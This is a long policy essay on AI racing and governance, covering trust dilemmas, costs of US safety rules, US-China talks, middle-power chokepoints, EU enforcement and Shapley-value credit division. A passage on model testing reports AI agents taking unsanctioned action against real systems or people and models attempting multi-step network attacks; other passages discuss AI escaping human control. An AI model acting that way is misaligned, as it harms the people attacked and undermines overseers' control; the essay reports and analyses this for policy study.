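Much of the argument about racing depends on what each government would do if it knew the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to race whatever the other does.

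The table gives invented payoffs to one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 7 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 3 |

The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma differ in the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back, which is 7 in the first and 12 in the second. In the trust dilemma, the country should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should race however likely the rival is to hold back.

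Katzke and Futerman defend the lower figure by arguing that winning a race is worse than it looks. They start from the belief, held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a great power's army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever commanded it could use it to overturn democracy at home.

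The argument holds for anyone who accepts those premises, but governments may not accept them. Alexander thinks Chinese leaders mostly do not believe in superintelligence and plan to win by using somewhat weaker AI more widely, in factories and weapons. If so, they have little reason to race for superintelligence or to sign a treaty limiting it. Other leaders may be confident they could control the system, and they would put the payoff from winning closer to 12.

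Even in a trust dilemma, each side has to be able to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think verification can succeed because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful while the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to the public.

### "If we slow down, China wins"

Alexander tests this objection by estimating how much American safety rules would cost. He starts from a tenfold American lead in total compute, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. He considers SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, which mainly require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results.

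He estimates the cost of testing from the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work, which he puts at about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a large company. He expects training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the expense would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% in total. He adds another 1% for the next likely demands, which are outside audits and chips that report their location. A 2% rise in costs would reduce a lead of 10x to about 9.8x. For comparison, he cites the Institute for Progress' calculation that large chip sales could reduce the lead to about 2x.

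Alexander admits that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply costs by 2.6 and reduce the lead to 3.9x. That loss would be serious, but smaller than the loss from large chip sales.

The estimate is weakest for rules that delay a company rather than raise its costs. If a tenfold lead equals one to two years, a 2% increase in costs uses up three to six days of it. A rule that held back each model for 60 days (an invented figure) would use up as much as 60 days, or 8% to 16% of the lead, with almost no effect on the training budget. The loss would be smaller if the company could train its next model in the meantime. A six-month pause in training would use up a quarter to a half of the lead. Alexander's figure of 1% allows for some delay, but it comes from unnamed staff and covers only light rules. He responds to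 worries about a pause by saying that most supporters want a mutual one.

Compute may also be a poor measure of the lead. Alexander says each country quickly learns or steals most of the other's advances. If so, the United States could lose its lead through bad security even without slowing down, and rules that protect models from theft could leave it further ahead. This is one reason he thinks safety rules might help the United States in the race. He accepts that rules on how schools, hospitals and small businesses use AI could do more damage, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use.

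Even a slowdown that helps China can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 20% if an American company is first to build a dangerous system and 30% if a Chinese company is, and China has a 10% chance of being first. The total risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%. Now suppose an American slowdown gives researchers time to lower the American figure to 15% but doubles China's chance of being first. The total risk falls to 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%. The slowdown would increase the total risk only if it raised China's chance above 40%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who objects that "China wins" is making a claim about each of them. Many people who say it also care about who holds power after a safe outcome, which needs a separate measure.

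### Replaceability and the slowdown debate of 2026

Companies make a similar argument about each other. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for this is replaceability, meaning that if one developer stops, others will do the same work, perhaps less carefully.

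Replaceability is the claim that competitors would take over paused work and so offset the reduction in risk. Suppose a pause would directly remove 2 points of risk. If competitors took over 80% of the paused work and did it 1.5 times as dangerously, they would add 2.4 points. The offset would be 1.2 (2.4 divided by 2), and the pause would increase risk by 0.4 points overall.

It is doubtful that competitors could take over that much. Those that already train models as fast as their chips allow can't immediately do more research, although they might win customers and buy more chips later. Every company can also use the same argument as an excuse not to pause. Each could be right that its own pause would achieve little, even if all of them would prefer a joint one. A company that judges its own lead also has a motive to conclude that the lead is too small to allow a pause.

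The same reasoning supports coordination, since nobody takes over the work if everyone slows down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment.

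Altman's promise is a small example of imitation, and some evidence against the assumption that a company acting alone achieves nothing. But evaluators cost far less than a slowdown and don't by themselves slow anything, so his promise is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would match a costly pause. The American government was also unenthusiastic. Trump said later that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

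### After Shenzhen

Whether China would match an American slowdown depends partly on dialogue between the two governments. Officials held their first talks on AI during a round of trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans to exchange methods for testing models before release. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

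The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account says that AI should stay under human control but names no limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to humans. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of their contents or of when the two sides would negotiate them.

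None of this commits either country to slowing down, and Bessent said that the competition would continue. An analyst therefore cannot assume that China would match an American slowdown. The talks also do not show that China would refuse, since Washington has not offered to slow down. It is better to estimate the probability that China would match a slowdown and test how much the conclusion depends on that estimate. In an example with invented figures, a slowdown would lower the risk by 3 points if China matched it and raise it by 1 point if China did not. The slowdown would then be worth doing if the chance of a match were above 25%.

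The trade truce shows that the United States and China can sometimes agree to limit their actions against each other. China is suspending its mineral ban and some of its tariffs while the United States holds back tariffs of its own. But each side can see whether the other's shipments arrive, and can quickly restore its restrictions if they don't. A secret AI training run is harder to detect, and a country that has fallen behind under an AI agreement cannot recover the lost time by cancelling it.

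The incident channel could reduce the risk of conflict even if neither country slows down, by making either less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. An estimate should count that benefit separately from any effect on the race.

### Wargames

An analyst working alone tends to think of responses that seem sensible to them. A wargame brings in other people to look for responses the analyst might miss. Teams play governments or companies and choose what to do in a situation the organisers describe. A referee decides what happens next, and the teams choose again. To study a national action, organisers can run the game once with the action and once without it, then ask the players why they responded as they did.

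A game about American chip sales might have been useful in 2025, because the Institute for Progress underestimated how far Beijing would restrict imports. A player who knew Chinese industrial policy well might have persuaded the institute to take that possibility more seriously. One such suggestion is enough reason to add a response to the analysis, even if nobody repeats it in another game.

The share of games in which a response occurs is a bad estimate of its probability. Suppose the team playing China retaliates in three games out of four. Even if the games were independent draws from the real decision, the standard 95% confidence interval for the probability would run from 19% to 99%. A response that never appears in five games could still have a 45% chance of appearing in each one, since five misses in a row would then happen about 5% of the time.

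More games with the same kind of players would narrow the interval, but the main problem would remain: the players are not the people who will decide. Organisers choose the players, often from think tanks and former officials they already know, and also set the opening crisis, the options and the referee. Players may act more boldly than a real minister because they risk nothing by starting an imaginary trade war. They may also act more cautiously if their employer is watching. A thousand such games would give a precise estimate of how often these players retaliate under these rules, but the analyst would still need other evidence to judge what Beijing would do.

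## What countries without frontier developers can change

Analysts disagree most about the leverage of middle powers that host no frontier developer. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), these countries share a common difficulty in that they can neither license nor tax the companies whose models they want to govern. Such a country could still threaten to withhold something the developers need, set conditions for selling in its market, test models, persuade other governments, or protect its own people. Some analysts think a group of these countries could stop the United States and China from building superintelligence. Others think these countries cannot affect American or Chinese development at all and should spend their effort elsewhere.

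### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a supply-chain step that few firms or countries can perform and that others cannot soon replace. Advanced AI chips depend on several chokepoints outside the United States. *The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, points to high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, chipmaking equipment from Japan, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the chips.

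Any of these countries could cause enormous disruption. Usable leverage is harder to obtain, because the threat has to change what the developers do. As a rough rule, a threat works if the target expects to lose more by refusing than by agreeing:

q × L × T > C

L is the target's loss per month, T is the number of months until it finds a substitute, q is its estimate of the probability that the country will carry out the threat, and C is what it would lose by meeting the demand.

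Suppose a halt would cost the United States $10 billion a month for two years, or $240 billion in all, and American officials think there is a 10% chance that the country would carry out its threat. (All these figures are invented.) The expected loss is $24 billion. Washington would refuse to stop training more powerful models if that cost $100 billion, but it might let foreign inspectors test them if that cost $5 billion. The same chokepoint can therefore be strong enough to get inspectors in even if it is far too weak to stop a race. But the rule leaves out pride and precedent. A government may reject even a cheap demand because it expects another to follow.

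The cost to the country and its exposure to retaliation both affect q. If carrying out the threat would cost the country $60 billion in lost sales and $90 billion from American retaliation, officials in Washington will doubt that it would do so to get an inspection. They might believe the threat if the country's leaders seemed convinced that the alternative was extinction.

ASML is the usual test case for leverage from a supply chokepoint. According to guywj, the company gave Europe almost no leverage in the negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because Washington could escalate in security, finance and trade. The case is good evidence about exposure to retaliation but weaker evidence about threats, because the Dutch were resisting American demands to restrict sales to China, not threatening to cut off the United States. China's mineral controls, which helped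 make Washington back down in 2025, show that a chokepoint can give leverage to a country able to withstand the response.

Pooling several chokepoints, as guywj proposes, would add less disruption than it might seem, because a single missing input can already stop chip production. The main benefit would be that Washington could no longer punish one country at a time. Pooling would also combine cutoffs that take effect at different speeds. Without new lithography machines, factories could keep using the ones they have, so the shortage would build up slowly, whereas a halt in memory or finished chips would hurt within months. Developers would still keep the chips they already owned. A halt that slows training only from 2029 cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2028 unless the threat of it changes behaviour beforehand.

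A threat also encourages the target to find substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with Washington for decades. A Dutch or Korean threat would give Americans the same reason to build their own machines or memory, so T would probably be shorter the second time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt that chips are a permanent chokepoint: better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market.

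Much of the writing on chokepoints is about how countries could use them to become richer and safer from American domination, rather than to prevent a catastrophe. guywj wants to trade them for access to American models. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers help the United States against China in return for guaranteed access, and be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses. Success could raise or lower the probability of a catastrophe. Forethought expects that stronger middle powers might press the superpowers to slow down, but also that having more powerful states could make war and reckless racing more likely.

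### Selling in Europe

A market-access rule reduces worldwide risk only if the company would rather comply than leave the market, and if complying changes the model or how the company handles it everywhere. The regulator must also keep enforcing the rule when the company's own government objects.

Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over the second condition. European data-protection law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild their data systems, and running a weaker system elsewhere made no economic sense. One side argues that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers more paperwork. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and that a separate model for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide.

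Each side is probably right about some of the duties. A company need not change anything it does in California to write a longer risk report for EU regulators. If it must remove a dangerous ability before release, it has to change the model, unless it launches the model elsewhere and keeps it out of Europe. In that case, Europeans lose the product and most of the worldwide risk remains.

Few other jurisdictions have a rule of this kind to enforce. In the twenty that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including the EU, only 22% of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Most of the prohibitions cover what people do with AI rather than what a model can do, so authorities usually cannot act until harm has occurred.

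The answer therefore depends mostly on the European case. The AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Leicht had predicted in January that American pressure would defeat any burdensome enforcement. The record since August tests that prediction, but the number of fines is a poor measure of enforcement, because EU investigations of large technology companies often take more than a year and a company that quietly complies is never fined.

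Suppose an analyst sees a 30% chance that the EU would hold firm against American pressure. The analyst puts the chance of no fine by the end of 2026 at 95% if the EU would hold firm and 99% if it would yield, so seeing no fine by then would lower the 30% only to 29%. Now suppose a developer changed a model at the Commission's request despite the US government's public objection. The analyst had thought this 15% likely if the EU would hold firm and 1% likely if it would yield, so this one case would raise the original 30% to 87%. These numbers are invented, but evidence of European leverage has to come from cases like this, in which a developer gives something up to comply even though the US government supports the developer.

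### Testing other countries' models

A technical institute reduces risk if it gets access in time, it finds a danger that others would have missed, and somebody acts on the finding. The last step is the weakest. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no evaluation body in their sample has the power to act on its results.

Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the planned release of its weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone run it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the results. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3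 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten, though the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Neither institute could order Moonshot to hold the model back, but they could use their report to warn companies with weak networks that a freely available model would soon be able to break into them. This would help the companies protect themselves, but it would not give the institutes control over development.

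Britain's contribution is also smaller than the total benefit of testing, because others test too. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the American government, the British institute, private organisations and the company's staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An analyst should credit Britain only with finding dangers that the other testers would have missed or found too late.

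### The case for large leverage

Diplomacy affects the risk only if it changes what the United States or China does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by those two countries. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, in work from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, ask how middle powers could begin without them. They make the strongest case that middle powers could have large leverage, starting from a model of how a race to superintelligence would end.

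In their model, Amadori and colleagues assume that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly decides geopolitical outcomes. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow until it can overpower every other country. The race ends when one country dominates, humanity loses control of the AI, or a lagging superpower starts a war while it still can. A middle power cannot win this race, but it can ally itself with a superpower and hope, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". This succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of the AI, avoids a devastating war, and then chooses to respect an ally that can no longer resist it. Middle powers therefore have a strong reason to stop the race, even if that requires great sacrifices.

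The assumption about a growing lead carries much of the argument. A simple growth equation, which is not part of their model, shows what it requires:

dA/dt = kA^(1+φ)

In the model, a country's AI capability A grows at a rate of kA^(1+φ), where k is a constant and φ measures how much being ahead speeds up further progress. Suppose the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. If φ is −1, both gain the same amount each year and the ratio between them shrinks towards 1. If φ is 0, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays at 2. If φ is 1 and k is 0.2 per year, the leader reaches 10 after two years and the follower 1.7, so the ratio grows to about 6. To say that "the lead can only grow" is to claim that φ is above zero and that the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's advances. Woodward and Rogoyski see the gap between open and closed models narrowing on cyber tasks. This shows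 how much copying would have to stop for the lead to keep growing, but it does not refute the model, in which the lead keeps growing only after AI automates most research.

If progress stalls before that point, Amadori and colleagues accept that outcomes become harder to predict.

The proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Members would restrict AI-related trade with countries outside the agreement. Penalties would rise from trade restrictions through sanctions to economic isolation as a country did more dangerous research, and members would claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. Members would impose each penalty together, so that any retaliation fell on the whole group. As the group grew, staying out would do a country more harm, and a superpower might eventually join to put pressure on its rival.

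A coalition could be large enough to meet the GDP and population thresholds and still have little leverage over AI. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada together have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join them. A group that included India and the largest European economies could meet both thresholds without Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, which hold the main chokepoints in chip production. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the treaty led by the United States and China, argues that a coalition need not include every country if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. A coalition without the United States would lack much of that control.

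Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose success would lower the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, and failure would raise it by 1 point by making conflict more likely. The attempt would reduce the expected risk if its chance of success were above 1 in 16. If failure raised the risk by 5 points, the chance would have to be above 1 in 4. These figures are invented, but they show why someone can support the plan while thinking it unlikely to work. They also show why the chance that the pressure leads to war deserves as much attention as the chance of success.

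### Leicht's objections

Leicht calls the proposal admirably honest about what it would take to constrain the superpowers, but sees this as evidence against trying. He expects members to defect because the plan has no way to back out partway and greatly rewards any country that defects. Joint penalties partly answer this objection by spreading the retaliation across members. However, Washington could still offer one member cheap access to the best models, or a security guarantee, in return for leaving.

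His more general objection is that foreign regulation works best when few people are watching, because mid-level officials can agree on the rules and companies can build their procedures around them before anyone powerful objects. He thinks European data-protection law may have succeeded this way. Now governments treat AI as a strategic issue, and the American administration watches for foreign rules that bind American companies, so opposition comes before the rules are established. The argument is plausible but relies heavily on one example. Publicity could also help a regulator if voters at home wanted it to stand firm.

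Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European rules, and advocates in middle powers lose influence when they ask their governments to use scarce leverage for the benefit of the whole world. He doesn't measure either harm, but even a small one could matter. Suppose a campaign raises the chance that the coalition forms from 2% to 5%, and that the coalition would lower the risk by 2.2 percentage points on average. The campaign then lowers the risk by about 0.07 points. If it also made an American safety law 7 percentage points less likely, and that law would have lowered the risk by 1 point, the harm would cancel the benefit.

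He accepts that the chokepoints give countries in the chip supply chain "real leverage", but writes that using it would be economically suicidal. He even fears that these countries might try to halt AI development if the next few years go badly enough for them. That fear is hard to reconcile with his claim that middle powers will never influence development, since others tend to believe a desperate government's threats.

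### Protection at home

Leicht wants safety advocates to help middle powers prepare for AI that they do not control. He calls for better defences against misuse, because criminals will see rich, poorly prepared populations as targets. He also calls for an economic strategy, because if workers lose their incomes to American companies, their government cannot tax those companies to compensate the workers. Leicht and Dean Ball develop this economic strategy in *The Race Worth Winning*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

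Protection works if the country can recognise the threat in time, if the defence works against more capable AI than today's, and if attackers cannot bypass it. It mostly improves national welfare. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) measures resilience by a country's benefits from AI minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. To take invented figures, a country with benefits of 100 and damage of 40 has a net benefit of 60, while one that adopts AI later, with benefits of 90 and damage of 20, has a net benefit of 70. That is a good reason for a finance ministry to invest in resilience, but most of the incidents Jackson has in mind would fall well below a national or global catastrophe.

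Some of Leicht's programme would reduce the worldwide risk too. A vaccine system that could stop an engineered pandemic early would protect other countries. He also expects new military technology to spread unevenly and provoke wars, which better national strategies might prevent. National resilience would achieve very little against an American or Chinese AI system that escaped human control and could defeat any defence. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from such a system can accept everything Leicht says about tractability and still conclude that his alternative would barely reduce the danger.

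### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the American government barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with immediate effect, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Less than two weeks earlier, Winter-Levy and his co-authors note, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only for selected American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners with Washington, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

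The episode confirms that the United States can cut off its allies within hours and without consulting them. Leicht had warned in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* on 13 May that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective", and for nineteen days it was even more restricted than he had predicted. British users were not exempt, even though Britain had helped test Fable's safeguards.

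It is much weaker evidence that Washington will use access to coerce its allies. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht argues that the motive was domestic cybersecurity and that officials did not seriously consider the effect on other countries. The letter is not public, and Tech Policy Press reports competing accounts of what prompted it. Anthropic says that other available models could find the same software flaws. If so, attackers could have switched models, offsetting nearly all of any reduction in misuse.

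The restoration of access also does not show that allied protests worked. The French president complained publicly, but Anthropic also tightened its safeguards. American customers had lost the models too, which gave the US government its own reason to end the ban quickly. If companies learn to separate users by nationality, the next ban will harm Americans less and could last longer.

Dependence also varies with the task. CEPA, a think tank, says that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers, including makers of Chinese open models. These models may be good enough for ordinary work, but they were not good enough for the hardest cyber tasks. In the July tests, one of them, Kimi K3, did not take full control of the target software in any of the 41 trials of one benchmark, while the best closed models succeeded in about twenty.

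Market-access rules rely on companies wanting to keep their foreign customers. For the European strategy, the most worrying part of the June events is therefore that the US government overrode the commercial interest of a company that reports hundreds of millions of users. It might also override a company's interest in keeping its European customers by telling it to ignore the EU.

### What would change each side's mind

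Some people expect countries without frontier developers to have a lot of leverage over AI risk, and others expect them to have little. The table lists the assumptions they disagree on and, for each one, an observation that would be evidence for or against it.

| Question | Large leverage | Little leverage | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the leader's advantage keep growing? | Yes, once AI automates research | No, rivals copy it | The gap between the best and second-best country's models after that point |
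| Would a middle power use its chokepoint? | Yes, if it feared extinction | No, the cost is ruinous | A law that commits it to halt exports if a developer crosses a stated line |
| Would a coalition hold? | Yes, members share the retaliation | No, Washington picks them off | Whether members keep a modest joint restriction when one gets a tempting offer |
| Can the EU enforce its rules? | Yes, companies need the market | No, Washington intervenes | A costly change to a model despite American objections |
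| Does campaigning abroad harm safety policy in America? | Little | A great deal | A survey in which randomly chosen Americans read that the same proposal came from Europe or from the United States |

The survey would be cheap, and someone could run it next month. The first question may have no answer until it is too late to use the answer.

The second depends on the baseline risk. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% will not wreck its main export industry to reduce it. One that puts it at 30% might, and other governments would find its threat easier to believe. Many disagreements about leverage are therefore partly disagreements about how dangerous AI is. But the evidence that would convince a middle power's leaders might also convince the superpowers that superintelligence is within reach, and Amadori and colleagues warn that even complete economic isolation may not stop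 them then. If so, the coalition's threat can work only after it becomes credible and before the superpowers are willing to defy it, and nobody knows how long that period is or whether it exists.

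## Dividing the effect when several countries must act

When an outcome depends on several countries acting together, each can estimate its own effect correctly, but adding the estimates can overstate their combined effect. Suppose three countries make the same part for AI chips and agree to withhold it from developers that refuse inspections. The agreement would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points (an invented figure), but only if all three keep to it, because developers could buy from any country that left. Given that the other two take part, each country's counterfactual effect is therefore 3 points. Adding the three effects gives 9 points, which is three times the agreement's effect and might be more than the whole baseline risk.

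Now suppose two countries make different parts, neither of which developers can replace. A halt by either country would make developers accept inspections, and both countries halt. If one had not halted, the other would still have achieved V, so each country's effect is zero, although together they achieved V. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so neither made a counterfactual difference. Dividing each effect by the number of countries would correct the total for the three suppliers, but here it would still give each country an effect of zero.

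### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a division that always adds up to the total. Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, introduced what economists now call the Shapley value. Imagine that the countries join one at a time, and record how much each adds at the moment it joins. A country's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining:

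Shapley value = average of [v(S with the country) − v(S)]

Here S is the group that joined before the country, and v(S) is the reduction in risk that this group would achieve by itself.

When three supplier countries must all take part, the first two to join add nothing and the last adds V. Each country is last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is V/3. When either of two countries is enough, the first to join adds V and the second adds nothing. Each country is first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is V/2.

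The method also works when the countries have different roles. Suppose an agreement needs country A and at least one of B and C. A adds V in the four of six joining orders where it isn't first, so its value is 2V/3. B adds V only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each gets V/6. If all three take part, their simple counterfactual effects are V, zero and zero. These also sum to V, but B and C get no credit, even though A would have achieved nothing without at least one of them.

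The Shapley value is the only formula with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total, countries with identical roles get identical shares, and a country that never adds anything gets nothing. When two separate projects are combined, each country's share is the sum of its shares in the two projects.

### Should a government maximise its share?

Sempere recommends the Shapley value for choosing actions as well as for giving credit. In one of his examples, twenty people can either do a joint project worth 100 units, which fails if anyone is missing, or each do a separate project worth 10, for a total of 200. Each person can count the joint project as a personal effect of 100, so it looks better than a separate project. But the Shapley value of taking part is only 5, so people who maximise it will choose the separate projects and produce more in total.

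This argument depends on what each person expects the others to do. Someone who expects the others to work separately would achieve nothing by joining, as the simple counterfactual already shows. If the other nineteen have irrevocably committed to the joint project, leaving it gains 10 and loses 100. Someone who compared their Shapley value of 5 with that 10 would leave, which is the wrong choice, because a fair share of the credit is not the same as the difference a decision makes.

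A defender of the Shapley value could treat the nineteen commitments as fixed and calculate shares only among people still deciding. That gives the right answer, but when only one person is left to decide, the Shapley value equals the ordinary counterfactual effect, as Sempere notes. The useful part of his argument for a government is the warning about comparing 100 with 10. If all twenty could still change their plans, somebody should propose that they switch.

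### What the calculation needs

The Shapley value requires an estimate of what every possible group of countries would achieve. Three countries form eight groups, counting the empty one. For the 22 leaders who signed the September call for control of frontier models, there are about 4.2 million possible groups, so an analyst would have to simplify, for example by assuming that the result depends only on how many countries join.

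The analyst may not know how many countries must act to produce the effect. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes charities that try to end harmful customs, which people follow until enough others stop. Nobody knows the tipping point beforehand, so nobody can calculate the Shapley values. AI agreements have a similar problem. The proposed middle-power agreement states how much of the world's GDP and population must join before it takes effect, but that threshold doesn't show how many members it would need to change what developers do.

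Not knowing the threshold matters less for dividing the effect when the countries have identical roles. If five such countries together achieve an effect V, each is credited with V/5, whether the agreement needed three of them or all five. The threshold matters much more when a country is deciding whether to join.

The answer also depends on who counts as a player, so an analyst can flatter a country by choosing the list of players. Sempere describes an organisation whose reminders lead an extra 500,000 people in an Indian state to get vaccinated, using facilities that the government provides. If the government is one player, the organisation's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary, the organisation's share falls to about 45,000 for the same reminders. Similarly, if an analyst split one of the three chip suppliers into a government and a company,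 both necessary, each of the four players would get V/4. That country's combined share would rise from a third to a half, and each of the other two would fall from a third to a quarter.

### The chance of being pivotal

Before an agreement exists, a government does not know who else will join. It can still estimate the probability that its own decision will settle the result. Suppose five countries are considering an agreement that achieves V if at least four join, and nothing otherwise. A country is pivotal if exactly three of the other four join. If each joins independently with probability p, the chance of this is

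4p³(1 − p)

because there are four ways to choose the country that stays out, the other three join with probability p³, and the chosen one stays out with probability 1 − p. Multiplying by V gives the expected effect of joining. The last column uses an invented V of 2 percentage points.

| p | Chance of being pivotal | Expected effect | If V is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.03V | 0.05 points |
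| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25V | 0.50 points |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.29V | 0.58 points |

At p = 0.2 the agreement will probably fail whatever the country does. At p = 0.9 there is a 66% chance that all four others join and the agreement succeeds without the country. The country's chance of being pivotal is highest at p = 0.75, where it reaches 42%.

These figures are sensitive to the threshold. With p = 0.5, the chance of being pivotal is 0.38 if three members are enough and 0.06 if all five are needed. A government could therefore have good reason to negotiate over the threshold before deciding whether to join.

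The same approach gives a better answer when action by either of two countries would be enough. If there is a 20% chance that one country will drop out, the other's expected effect is 0.2V instead of zero, because it provides a backup.

### When countries influence each other

Governments rarely decide independently, and sometimes a common cause moves them all. Suppose, in an invented example, that an alarming AI incident has a probability of 0.5, and that each of the four other countries joins with probability 0.9 after an incident and 0.1 without one. Each country's overall probability of joining is 0.5, but the probability that exactly three join is 0.15, compared with 0.25 if they decided independently, because they tend to join or stay out together. If the government can wait to see whether the incident happens, it should use 0.29 for this probability if it does and 0.004 if it doesn't.

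Being unsure of p has a similar effect. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average chance of being pivotal is 0.2, which is also each country's Shapley share of V. But an analyst usually knows something about p, so this match is a poor reason to use the Shapley value as a forecast. *The roll-call interpretation of the Shapley value with dependent cooperation* finds that, in the related case where voters declare their votes one after another, the chance of settling the result equals the Shapley value only if the voters' decisions are statistically interchangeable. Governments' decisions are not interchangeable, because Canada's decision is probably better evidence of Britain's than of India's.

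One country's decision can also cause others to join, through imitation or pressure, or to stay out because they hope to benefit for free. Let q be the probability that each other country joins if this one does, and r the probability if it does not. Joining then raises the chance of success by

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴ − r⁴

The first two terms give the chance that at least three of the others join, and r⁴ is the chance that all four join without this country. The formula assumes that the four decide independently once they have seen what this country does.

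| r | q | Expected effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12V |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25V |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41V |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03V |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18V |

A country's influence over others increases the effect of joining by the largest proportion when an agreement looks unlikely. Raising the other countries' chances of joining from 20% to 40% makes the effect about seven times as large. A country that wants to start a coalition is therefore relying mainly on its influence, and should have some evidence that it has this influence.

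### Parfit's mistakes
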